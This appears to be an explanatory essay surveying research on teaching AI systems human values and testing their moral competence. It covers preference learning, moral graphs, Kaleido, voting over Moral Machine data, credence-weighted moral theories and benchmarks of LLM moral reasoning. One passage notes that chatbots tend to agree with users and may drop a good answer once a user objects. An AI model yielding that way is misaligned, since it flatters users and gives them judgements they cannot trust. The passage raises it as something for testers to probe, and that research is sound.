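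The method first has to learn what each value means in practice, such as how sustainable each stretch of road is. Behaviour alone isn't enough, because if an agent always takes route A, we know it prefers A to B and C, but not whether it prefers B to C. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use preference-based learning, in which experts compare pairs of routes and indicate how much better one is than the other on a single value. A neural network learns scores that reproduce these comparisons, using the same logistic formula as a choice model.

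The program then estimates the agent's weights, starting with a guess. It works out how often an imaginary agent with those weights would use each stretch of road, and compares this with how often the real agent does. If the imaginary agent uses motorways less often than the real one, the program adjusts the weights to make motorways more attractive. It repeats this until the two patterns match as closely as possible.

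In one test, simulated firefighters balanced professionalism, which meant following good practice, against "proximity", which meant saving as many lives as possible even at great risk to themselves. The system's estimates of the weights on these two values were within about 0.002 of the true weights. Using these estimates and the meanings it had learned for the values, the system correctly predicted more than 99 percent of the firefighters' preferences between random pairs of action sequences.

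The other test used part of Shanghai's road network and added comfort as a third value. The program reproduced the agents' routes exactly, but it sometimes got their values wrong. One agent gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program's estimates were about 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45. It overestimated sustainability because fast roads in this simulation also tend to save fuel, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes. If the city opened a fast road on which cars burned a lot of fuel, the two sets could recommend different routes.

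Even these results came under very favourable conditions. The agents chose according to fixed weights, and the program had access to their complete decision policies, which is equivalent to observing an unlimited number of trips. Real people also act from habit and need. Somebody who takes the short route because they are late for a hospital appointment would look as if they cared little about pollution. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everybody agrees on what counts as sustainable or comfortable, and that the weights stay the same everywhere. They note that drivers might generally prefer efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas, and they plan to study how to include such contexts.

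### Asking people what they pay attention to

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words before asking them to compare cases. If Maya says that she wants the food banks to get equal amounts, the program can ask her about whole delivery plans instead of single vans, because her answers about single vans can't show how much she cares about equal amounts. Somebody still has to translate "equal amounts" into a formula, and Maya may not be sure whether she means equal amounts of food or equal amounts per visitor.

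Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, rely much more heavily on conversation. They think a word like "honesty" is too vague to guide a chatbot, so they define a value as a set of things someone pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. The person must care about these things for their own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, it has to be open, but that is only a practical requirement. Looking for somewhere quiet enough for an intimate conversation reflects something you value.

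In one method, a chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI system should respond to a particular request, such as a parent's question about disobedient children. The chatbot asks what the participant would pay attention to and summarises the answer on a *values card*. "Honesty" can become several cards. Someone with the card "Honest Exchange" looks for ways others could misinterpret their words, while someone with "Epistemic Humility" looks for the limits of their own evidence.

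Participants then see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that context. Klingefjord and colleagues say that a person considers one value wiser than another if, once they have learned to choose by it, they no longer need the other. This may be because the wiser value captures what mattered about the old one, or because it balances the old one with something else. Suppose Ana used to tell friends exactly what she thought of their work, then learned to check first what kind of help they wanted and found that she could still be honest without being cruel. She would probably call the second approach wiser, and she wouldn't need a complete moral theory to do so.

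The result is a *moral graph*. Each card is a point, and an arrow runs from one card to another if participants judged the second wiser in a given context. A model could follow the arrows to find the values that should guide its answer to a request.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, one of which was about abortion. 89.1 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Participants also said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them. These are good results for a process that has to win public acceptance, but they don't show that a model trained on the graph would behave well, because the researchers left that training for future work.

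### Who is speaking, and can a vote find the wiser value?

The interviewer is a chatbot that chooses the follow-up questions and writes the card, so a participant might agree with an eloquent summary of a value they had never held. Participants' overwhelming approval of the cards can't rule this out. Their feeling of greater clarity can't either, since they would presumably feel the same whether the chatbot had uncovered a value or helped to create one.

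Klingefjord and colleagues partly answer the concern that the chatbot interviewer supplies the values it records. The chatbot asks about meaningful choices people have made, and they argue that it is hard to describe what you attend to when living by a value if you have never lived by it. Researchers could test for the interviewer's influence by having different interviewers, including humans, question the same people. If the values cards differed between interviewers, or failed to predict people's later choices, the interviewer would be supplying much of the content.

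The method also filters what people can say. If a participant's first answer is "Abortion is murder", the chatbot moves on to the participant's own experiences, because the researchers want to get past ideological slogans. In the abortion case, the values that came out of the interviews included helping the girl find people with more life experience who could give her perspective, and encouraging her to make her own choice without imposing any agenda. A chatbot could do both, so the interviews found common ground about how to advise her. But someone who says that abortion is murder is also making a normative claim about the act, and may not accept a card about finding experienced people to talk to as a translation of that claim.

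The votes raise a different difficulty, because a vote records which value people *consider* wiser, and that descriptive fact doesn't show that the value is wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues reply in effect that moral learning doesn't need ultimate proof, only steps that people recognise as improvements. Ana's change of habit is a plausible example of such a step. But people can also feel wiser when they have become more cynical, and a majority could mistake that for progress.

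Values from people with relevant experience often rose to the top, which is the best evidence that the votes capture more than popularity. In the abortion case, these included values from women who had sought advice about abortion. Nobody had specified in advance whose experience counted. This suggests that participants can recognise a well-informed answer that they couldn't have given themselves, although experience of something doesn't guarantee good judgement about it.

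The definition of "wiser" works best when one value can absorb another, as Ana's did. Someone torn between their mother and a thousand strangers may have no wiser value to move to, because whichever they choose, they still care about the other. If they can only answer that one value or the other is wiser, the comparison becomes another forced choice and will hide their conflict, just as a question about two patients can.

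## What should a model do when values or people disagree?

Someone torn between their mother and a thousand strangers can say so, and a chatbot can help by setting out the considerations on each side. A self-driving car whose brakes have failed has to choose, even if every option means hitting someone. A system needs names for the conflicting considerations to describe a conflict, and it also needs a way to combine them to act on one.

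### Two lists of values

Researchers often borrow their names for values from psychology. *Moral Foundations Theory* holds that people base their moral judgements on five innate concerns. *Morality is Non-Binary* (Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah, 2024) pairs each with its opposite: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. People weigh these concerns differently. In a debate about immigration, one person may think mainly about equal opportunities and another about preserving the group's identity. Some psychologists have proposed liberty as a sixth foundation, but its status is still disputed, according to *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026).

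The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's *basic values* cover what people want from life in general. The standard list has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Benevolence is next to universalism and across from power.

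A model can learn such categories, but it seems to need human labels. Park and colleagues trained a small language model on about 35,000 tweets that people had labelled with moral foundations. Tweets about harm, loyalty and so on formed distinguishable clusters inside the model when training used the labels, but not when it used only the text.

Wu and colleagues trained five copies of a language model, one for each foundation, and combined their answers. On one question they report in detail, the best single copy scored 0.858 for similarity to a human-edited answer, and the best first-round combination scored 0.862. The gap is tiny, and the best combination was chosen from 104 candidates, compared with five for the best single copy.

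A fixed list of values can also hide a conflict. Suppose someone tells a lie to protect a friend's feelings. Schwartz counted both honesty and helpfulness as parts of benevolence, so a system that recorded only his ten values would put both sides of this conflict under one heading. In Moral Foundations Theory, the friend's feelings come under care, but honesty has no foundation of its own. Even the right heading can be too vague, since people on both sides of an argument about taxes can appeal to fairness.

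### Naming what is at stake

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed list with values, rights and duties that GPT-4 wrote for each situation. The 31,000 situations came from questions that visitors had typed into Delphi's public site. GPT-4 also labelled each value, right or duty as supporting the act, opposing it, or doing either depending on the context. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 of these considerations, about seven per situation. In the example of lying to protect a friend's feelings, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favour of it.

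Three people checked each item in a tenth of the data. All three approved 91 percent of the considerations and 87 percent of the labels. They suggested a missing consideration only 0.35 percent of the time, but someone who has just read seven plausible considerations may not think of an eighth, or may not bother to suggest one. The researchers also asked 613 people from a deliberately wide range of social groups whether they agreed with the considerations, and found no statistically significant differences between groups. Everyone in that study lived in the United States, so it can't show whether people elsewhere would agree.

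Sorensen and colleagues used ValuePrism to train a much smaller model, Kaleido. It can propose a consideration, estimate whether it is relevant, predict whether it counts for or against the act, and explain why. The full system produces a list by proposing 100 considerations and dropping those that seem irrelevant or repetitive. Its answers change with the context. If Leticia kisses Marco, consent could count for or against the kiss. If Marco doesn't agree, consent counts against it, and if he is sick, health becomes relevant and counts against it too.

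People preferred the largest version's lists to GPT-4's 58 percent of the time, partly because of their length. A medium-sized version also won 58 percent of the time when it listed about eleven considerations, but only 39 percent when it listed five, compared with GPT-4's average of seven. The relevance check mattered too, because without it the medium-sized version won 52 percent of the time with equally long lists.

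A system that looks for considerations on both sides may invent some. For a driver who honks ten times at someone who cut in, Kaleido listed a "duty to express displeasure". To test for this, Sorensen and colleagues wrote descriptions of ten terrible acts and ten plainly good ones. Kaleido found nothing in favour of the terrible acts or against the good ones. They call this limited evidence, and the system is probably more likely to invent duties in ordinary cases like the honking.

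### From a list to a verdict

Kaleido can also turn its list into a verdict on an act *a* by adding up the considerations:

*V*(*a*) = Σᵥ *R*(*v*, *a*) × *V*(*v*, *a*).

Here *R* is how relevant consideration *v* is, and *V*(*v*, *a*) holds the probabilities that *v* supports or opposes the act. Suppose that, for the lie, honesty and the friend's well-being each have a relevance of 0.9. Honesty has a 90 percent chance of opposing the lie, and well-being has a 90 percent chance of supporting it. Trust has a relevance of 0.5 and an 80 percent chance of opposing it. Support comes to 0.09 + 0.81 + 0.10 = 1.0 and opposition to 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.40 = 1.3, so the verdict goes against the lie. If a user thinks that trust only repeats what honesty already covers and sets its weight to zero, the two sides tie at 0.9.

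This kind of double counting looks like a risk. Courtesy, respect for others, harmony and a duty to be a considerate driver all counted against the honking, and they seem to be much the same objection. The weights are also doubtful, because Kaleido learned relevance by predicting whether GPT-4 would have listed a consideration. Its scores correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who found a consideration relevant.

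Even so, Kaleido's verdicts matched 75 percent of the labels in Moral Stories and 78 percent of those in ETHICS, though it was not trained on either dataset. Delphi, which was trained on both, matched 86 to 87 percent.

The totals also help predict disagreement. *Entropy* measures how evenly probability is spread, so it is highest when support and opposition are equal. Kaleido's entropy tended to be higher for scenarios that another dataset classed as ambiguous, and for Social Chemistry judgements that the worker expected fewer than half of people to share. When entropy is high, a chatbot could present both sides and leave the verdict to the user.

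### A distribution over theories

In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) want the output to show the different grounds on which people might defend an act. Someone who withholds information, for instance, may be trying to minimise harm, follow an institution's rules or protect a vulnerable person. Their system gives a distribution rather than a single verdict, dividing a total of 1 among consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and among 15 narrower theories, such as rule utilitarianism and the ethics of care.

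The researchers collected 450 cases, 30 for each narrow theory. Most appear to come from online forums, and the language model DeepSeek wrote more where the researchers couldn't find enough. DeepSeek also scored each case on the three broad theories, and the system used those scores as inputs. It picked the labelled narrow theory 88.9 percent of the time with the scores and 85.6 percent without them. The reported figures are all consistent with a test set of 90 cases, in which case the difference would be three cases.

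This accuracy measures how often the system's top answer matches a single label, so it doesn't test the rest of the distribution. How plural the output looks also depends partly on how much the researchers chose to sharpen the raw distributions, which were very spread out. Sharpening reduced the average entropy from 1.66 to 0.61.

A larger limitation is that the distribution doesn't show what each theory recommends. If a case comes out as 60 percent consequentialist and 40 percent deontological, a reader can't tell whether either theory permits the act. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't resolve conflicts between theories.

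### Putting it to a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, do resolve conflicts, by combining the views of 1.3 million Moral Machine players. They fit a choice model to each player's answers, which gives player *i* a list of weights **β**ᵢ. They then average the lists:

**β** = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **β**ᵢ.

In a crash, the car scores each outcome with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score. The researchers would use this method only when every technical solution has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

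No vote takes place during the crash, because there is no time to consult a million models. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a vote isn't needed if the averaged model describes society's preferences. In that case, the top-scoring outcome wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that meets three conditions, as most common voting rules do. The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never penalise an option for rising in somebody's ranking.

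To check how much the averaging loses, they compared the system's choices with the results of a Borda count, a vote in which each player's individual model ranks the options and gives more points to those it ranks higher. The two methods gave the same result in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten.

These figures don't show that the choices are right, or even that the models capture what the players think. Each player had answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation where each voter answered 30, the learned models picked the same winner as the voters' true preferences 84 percent of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out over so many people, although shared prejudices would not.

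They describe a more promising use of the method, in which a Pittsburgh charity decides where to send donated food. The voters are a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who know the problem well. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models of these voters predicted about 90 percent of their choices.

### What happens to the minority?

Suppose 70 percent of voters care only about saving younger people, and 30 percent care only about sparing those who cross legally. Averaging their weights gives 0.7 for youth and 0.3 for legality. If every dispute sets one younger person against one person crossing legally, the majority wins every time.

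Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse a model in which features vary by degree, so the minority can win when the age gap is small and the legal difference is large. They treat each group's weights as an arrow. If *θ* is the angle between the two groups' arrows and *α* is the minority's share of the population, the minority wins a fraction *φ*/*θ* of the disputes, where

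tan *φ* = *α* sin *θ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *θ*).

In the example the arrows are at right angles, so the 30 percent minority wins about 26 percent of disputes. If the groups were more opposed, with the arrows 150 degrees apart, the minority would win under 13 percent.

Whether that is unfair depends on the alternative. A separate majority vote on each dispute would give this minority nothing. Following one randomly chosen voter each time would give it exactly 30 percent, and nobody would gain by lying about their preferences, but a car might act on one eccentric voter's views. Feffer and colleagues also show that averaging rewards misreporting. If both groups can misreport their weights, the majority can cancel out whatever the minority reports. Whenever neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

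### Weighing theories by credence

Instead of combining people, a system can combine moral theories. A theory's *moral credence* is the degree of confidence, or share of support, that it has. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss a rule called *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, which picks the act *a* with the highest value of

Σₜ *c*(*t*) × *t*(*a*),

where *c*(*t*) is the credence in theory *t* and *t*(*a*) is the score it gives the act.

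*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) gives the example of a rescue robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can reach only one of two rooms. The left room holds insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Under utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.6, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0. Under a duty-based theory, which has a credence of 0.4, the left room scores 0 and the right room 3. Weighting the scores by credence gives a total of 0.6 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so the robot should save the patient.

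Other rules give different answers. A prompt in *MET* lists several ways for a language model to handle moral uncertainty, including relying on a single theory, choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome. If the robot followed the theory with the most credence, it would go left.

The robot goes right only because one theory's scores differ by 3 and the other's by 1, and it isn't obvious where such numbers would come from. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends the rule only when differences between scores are meaningful and comparable across theories. If they aren't comparable, one option is to rescale each theory's scores to have the same spread. The robot would then go left, if the spread is calculated from just these two rooms.

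The rule is also open to *fanaticism*, where a theory that hardly anyone believes decides the outcome because its scores are enormous. For example, a theory with a credence of 0.01 and a score of 1,000 for the left room could add 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 to that room's total, which would outweigh everything else.

### Should credence depend on the act?

Szabo and Modgil object that credences often come from simplified dilemmas where everyone knows what will happen. The robot doesn't know whether the blockade will last and has no time to work it out, so they think it should rely less on utilitarianism when judging the left room. Other circumstances can be a reason to rely less on rules. For example, an ambulance may need to break a rule against vehicles in a park, because whoever wrote the rule didn't foresee an emergency.

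In one version of the method, the system multiplies each credence by a factor between 0 and 1, then rescales the credences so that they add up to 1. If utilitarianism gets a factor of 0.1 for the left room, its credence there falls from 0.6 to 0.13. For the right room, where the consequences are clear, its credence stays at 0.6.

Letting credences differ between acts has a strange effect. Take two acts, L and R, and two theories, A and B, with invented scores:

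| Act | Score on A | Credence in A | Score on B | Credence in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| R | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

L scores higher than R on both theories, yet R has the higher total. This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires that if every theory ranks one act above another, the combined ranking does too. The violation couldn't happen if each theory had the same credence for both acts. With a credence of *p* in A, L would lead by 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, which is always positive. R wins here because most of the credence for L falls on its score of 2, while half of the credence for R falls on its score of 8.

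Szabo and Modgil compare this to *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. Their example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. By their account, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because more women had applied to the departments that were hard to get into.

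The invented scores can also be read as admission rates. Suppose an easy department admits all of its female applicants and 80 percent of its male applicants, while a hard department admits 20 percent of women and 10 percent of men. If 10 percent of the women and half of the men apply to the easy department, and the rest apply to the hard one, the university admits 28 percent of women and 45 percent of men. The departments correspond to theories, and the share of women or men applying to each department corresponds to the credence in that theory.

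The comparison explains the arithmetic, and Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation isn't a problem. But to find out whether Berkeley's departments favoured men, we should look at the admission rates within each department, because the overall rate also reflects which departments people applied to. By the same reasoning, we should look at the scores within each theory, and those favour L.

A better defence is that theories can agree because they rely on the same bad forecast. In another version of the robot's dilemma, two forms of utilitarianism both score the left room above the right, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3. Both of the left room's scores depend on the forecast that the blockade will last, while the 3 for the right room comes from a simple rule to save lives. The method scores the right room higher, by 2.6 to 2.2. It seems reasonable to save the patient if the forecast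 is poor.

The right room wins because the adjustment moves credence to the theory that scores it 3, which raises its total from 1.2 to 2.6. The method doesn't reach this result by discounting the forecast, since both theories receive a factor of 0.1 for the left room and rescaling cancels it out. The left room's total is 2.2 with or without the adjustment.

Putting the doubt into the scores would be more direct. Suppose the insulin would save 30 people, but only if the blockade lasts, which has a 2 percent chance. Going left then saves 0.6 people on average and going right saves one, so utilitarianism itself favours the patient. A robot with no time to estimate that chance would need a rough discount, but it should still apply the discount to the forecast.

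The method also has a technical problem, because it needs every theory to have a meaningful zero as well as comparable differences. If only the differences between a theory's scores have meaning, adding 10 to all of them should change nothing. But adding 10 to theory B's scores in the table raises L's total by 9 to 11.8 and R's by only 5 to 9.5, so L now wins.

A designer could avoid both the Pareto violation and the problem with zero by adjusting the credences once for the whole situation and using the same ones for every act. But the designer would then lose the feature Szabo and Modgil wanted, the ability to trust a theory about one room and doubt it about the other. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences in the way the two describe, or that machines should.

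Szabo and Modgil also suggest letting a person and a system work out the weights in conversation. In their example, Sally asks an assistant to plan a holiday and prefers Malaga to Lanzarote because of its carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she usually wants good value from her hotel, which favours Lanzarote. She replies that sustainability matters more this time, because the weather will be lovely and she will hardly be in the hotel. Szabo and Modgil describe this as a higher credence in consequentialism, but Sally doesn't seem to have become more confident in a moral theory. It is simpler to say that the hotel's value for money matters less because she will spend little time there. In the weighing reasons model, her spending little time there would be an attenuator.

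## Do current language models reason about values or imitate reasoning?

When Sally said that she would hardly be in her hotel, her assistant should have given less weight to its value for money. Any chatbot could write that, but it might do so either because something inside it represents how the time she spends there affects the importance of the price, or because people who discuss holidays often say such things. The sentence would be the same in both cases, but a chatbot that repeats what people often say will probably fail when a case is unlike anything they usually write about.

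*Moral competence* means producing suitable moral judgements because of the considerations that matter. The philosopher Joshua May, interviewed by UAB Reporter (2026), contrasts it with moral performance, which only requires giving suitable answers. Consciousness and feelings aren't part of the definition, so a machine could in principle be competent without them. May doesn't think current systems are competent but says future ones might be.

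### Three problems for anyone testing a model

May worked with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities on *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. The paper describes three problems with testing for moral competence.

Haas and colleagues use the term *facsimile problem* for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. Standard test questions can't rule this out, because models have trained on most of the questions and on what people have written about them. They therefore want adversarial tests, which use new cases where the familiar answer is wrong. One of their cases is a sperm donation within a family that would make a father the half-brother of his own child. The donation resembles incest, but nobody has sex with a relative, and if the mother is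 unrelated to the donor, the child runs no special risk of inherited disease. A model that condemns the donation for reasons they call "applicable to typical cases of incest" has probably reacted to the resemblance.

Another adversarial test is to argue with the model. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a model may abandon a good answer as soon as the user objects, or reach one only after the user supplies the evidence for it. Testers can also change the format of a question. May and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

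The second problem is that a moral judgement depends on many considerations, which interact. Nora's lie to her brother was worse if it made him miss a hospital appointment, but saying Sunday instead of Saturday would have made no difference. Testers can write many versions of one story, changing facts that matter in some and facts that don't in others. A competent model's verdicts should change with the first kind of fact but not with the second. Haas and colleagues want tests like this, which can give positive evidence of competence, as well as adversarial tests, most of which only look for failures.

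The third is *moral pluralism*. Norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, but a few companies supply models to the whole world. Haas and colleagues think these models should be able to work with several sets of moral beliefs, and they suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. Delphi, which labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, would have failed such a test. Better test questions wouldn't solve this problem, though, because somebody has to decide which local norms a model should follow and which it should challenge.

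Few existing tests meet these demands. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethics of language models between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested verdicts, and 66 used a fixed set of cases, which may have been in later models' training data. Only three tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information.

### Finding what matters in a messy story

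Test cases usually leave out irrelevant details, such as the weather and the furniture, and use words like "steal" and "lie" that make the moral issue obvious. This leaves the model with less to work out than somebody who comes across an injured stranger in the street, who has to pick out the injury from everything else they can see.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this help matters by dividing moral competence into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and saying what further information would help. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) did all five. Nearly 600 people then compared pairs of answers, written by models or members of the public, and chose the better one for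 each task.

The researchers scored the respondents with a logistic choice model that treated each respondent as an option. The first experiment used 12 published cases, including the story of Heinz, whose dying wife needs a drug he can't afford. Any large model has presumably been trained on that story many times. No model did significantly worse than the public on any task. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features, where its lead of 0.33 means it would beat the human answer about 58 percent of the time.

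The researchers wrote 12 new cases for the second experiment, leaving out morally loaded words and adding irrelevant details. This time, three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score of −0.35, or about 41 wins in 100 comparisons. The other three models and professional philosophers did about as well as the public. In the first experiment, four models had beaten the public at asking for further information, but only Gemini did so in the second.

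Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary test cases make models look better than they are. That seems right, but the new cases differed from the old ones in several ways, so the drop in performance could come from the irrelevant details, the plainer language or the models' unfamiliarity with the stories. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers for each case, so the human answers were better than average. And asking a model what other information it needs is an easier test than checking whether it notices missing information by itself.

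A later test with newer models gave a more favourable result. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short cases. The researchers asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, first by itself and then with added noise, which was an unrelated story with a happy, sad or neutral tone, trivial details, or an old conversation about something else. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. All date from the first half of 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

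The researchers didn't judge whether the lists were correct. They measured whether noise changed them. A separate program turned each feature into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and they compared two such lists, **a** and **b**, by their *cosine similarity*,

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

Here **a** · **b** is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |**a**| is the length of **a** pictured as an arrow. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers matched each feature with the most similar one in the other list, then averaged the scores. Lists from two unrelated cases scored about 0.61 on average. Lists from the same case with and without noise scored between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about.

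An average similarity score can hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists eight features of a medical case. With noise, it repeats seven of them almost exactly, each with a similarity of 0.95, but omits that the patient never consented. If the best remaining match for consent scores 0.6, the average is (7 × 0.95 + 0.6) / 8 ≈ 0.91. This is far above the score for unrelated cases, even though the model left out what may be the most important fact.

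The MORPH-1K cases were also easier in one respect than those in the 2025 experiment. Kilov and colleagues had removed morally loaded language from the earlier cases, but for MORPH-1K they preferred the candidates with the strongest moral vocabulary. The newer models may well be better at finding what matters, but the two tests don't show how much better.

### Answers that should have changed

Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score on their test by giving the same vague list every time. A list such as "harm, fairness and honesty" would stay the same however much noise was added. So we also need to know whether a model's answer changes when the case changes.

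Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 short scenarios. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of such scenarios correlated almost perfectly with people's. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of each scenario by altering a word or two, sometimes only a single letter. They then had 374 Americans and four models rate either the original or the reworded version from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

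| Original scenario | Changed scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | … on an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
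| Setting traps to kill stray cats | … to kill rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

People's ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points between the original scenarios and the changed ones. The models' ratings moved less: GPT-4o mini's by 0.4, GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 0.75, Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.2, and those of Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about ten million responses from psychology experiments, by 1.25. Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the changed ones.

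The near-perfect agreement on the original scenarios is therefore weak evidence of why the models agreed with people. A model that rates the shave as harshly as the humiliation seems to be reacting to the phrase "cut the beard off of a local elder", much as a program might react to the word "party" in Nora's story. It may instead have treated "shave" as a typing error, although the instructions warned that odd wording was intentional. People were unsure about some of the changed scenarios too. Their ratings of the shave varied widely, so the average of 0.5 doesn't mean most of them were neutral.

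Schröder and colleagues argue that the problem is inherent in the technology, because models learn from sequences of words and so should generalise only to similar sequences. But Llama moved nearly three times as far as GPT-4o mini, which suggests that the size of the failure depends on the model. None of the four models writes out its reasoning before it answers, and all are old by the standards of late 2026, so their failures don't show whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would make the same mistakes. Testing the newer models would be cheap, although the 30 pairs are now public and new ones would be a better test.

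Models can also change their answers when they shouldn't. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that small changes to the labels in a prompt altered older models' apparent preferences in Moral Machine dilemmas. A model can have both this fault and the opposite one, failing to change its answer when it should.

### Models that don't hesitate

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices with people's in the kidney dilemmas from earlier sections. Both had seen the same 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The models, released in 2024 and the first half of 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3.

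The models mostly shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they matched people less reliably on dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer. The researchers suggest that people considered what would happen to the families, and that some of the models gave this little weight.

People chose the less popular patient 17 percent of the time. The models answered the whole set 60 times each and departed from their usual choices between 0.2 and 6 percent of the time. Dickerson and colleagues take this as a sign that models hide reasonable disagreement. That interpretation is right if somebody uses a model to represent the public, but the difference isn't evidence that a model is more certain than a person, because the human figure combines many people with different priorities.

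A second version of the experiment is more informative because it let respondents flip a coin instead of choosing. People often did so, but models "almost never do this", Hosseini says in *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State University article (Fetzer, 2026). Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but their indecision still didn't match people's very well.

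It is less clear whether hesitation shows competence. Someone may choose to flip a coin because they see that both patients have a strong claim, a moral insight that a confident answer fails to convey. Hosseini suggests that people may instead want to avoid responsibility for the choice. A model could also learn to say "flip a coin" at about the right rate without representing either patient's claim. Better evidence of competence would be a model that hesitates over the pairs people find hard, can explain which facts make them hard, and stops hesitating when one of those facts changes.

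### Tests of imitation, and tests of written reasoning

In a *moral Turing test*, judges try to tell a machine's moral answers from a person's. For *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) collected yes-or-no answers with short justifications for 60 scenarios from 30 people and two 2022 versions of GPT-3.5. They then asked 230 judges to guess whether a person or a machine had written each answer, and paid them five cents for each correct guess. Judges saw about 46 answers each and earned $1.46 on average, so they were right roughly 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

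Style partly revealed which answers came from machines, since people wrote "I" more often and the models were more pedantic. For scenarios such as pushing somebody off a bridge to save five others, judges preferred the models' justifications but agreed less with any answer they believed a machine had written. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) points out another weakness of the test, that a machine can fail by giving answers that seem better than a person's.

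This test is a poor way to investigate the facsimile problem, however well the judges do. A perfect imitation of moral reasoning would pass, and a machine that reasons competently might fail because its prose is stiff.

Many recent models produce a *reasoning trace*, a passage of working before the final answer, which researchers can examine. *MoReBench* (2025) scores these traces on 1,000 morally ambiguous scenarios, using a list of what good reasoning about each scenario should include. According to Scale AI's *MoReBench* page, the scores were largely uncorrelated with the models' scores in mathematics and coding. If that still holds, we can't assume that a model that is good at mathematics or coding will also reason well about moral questions.

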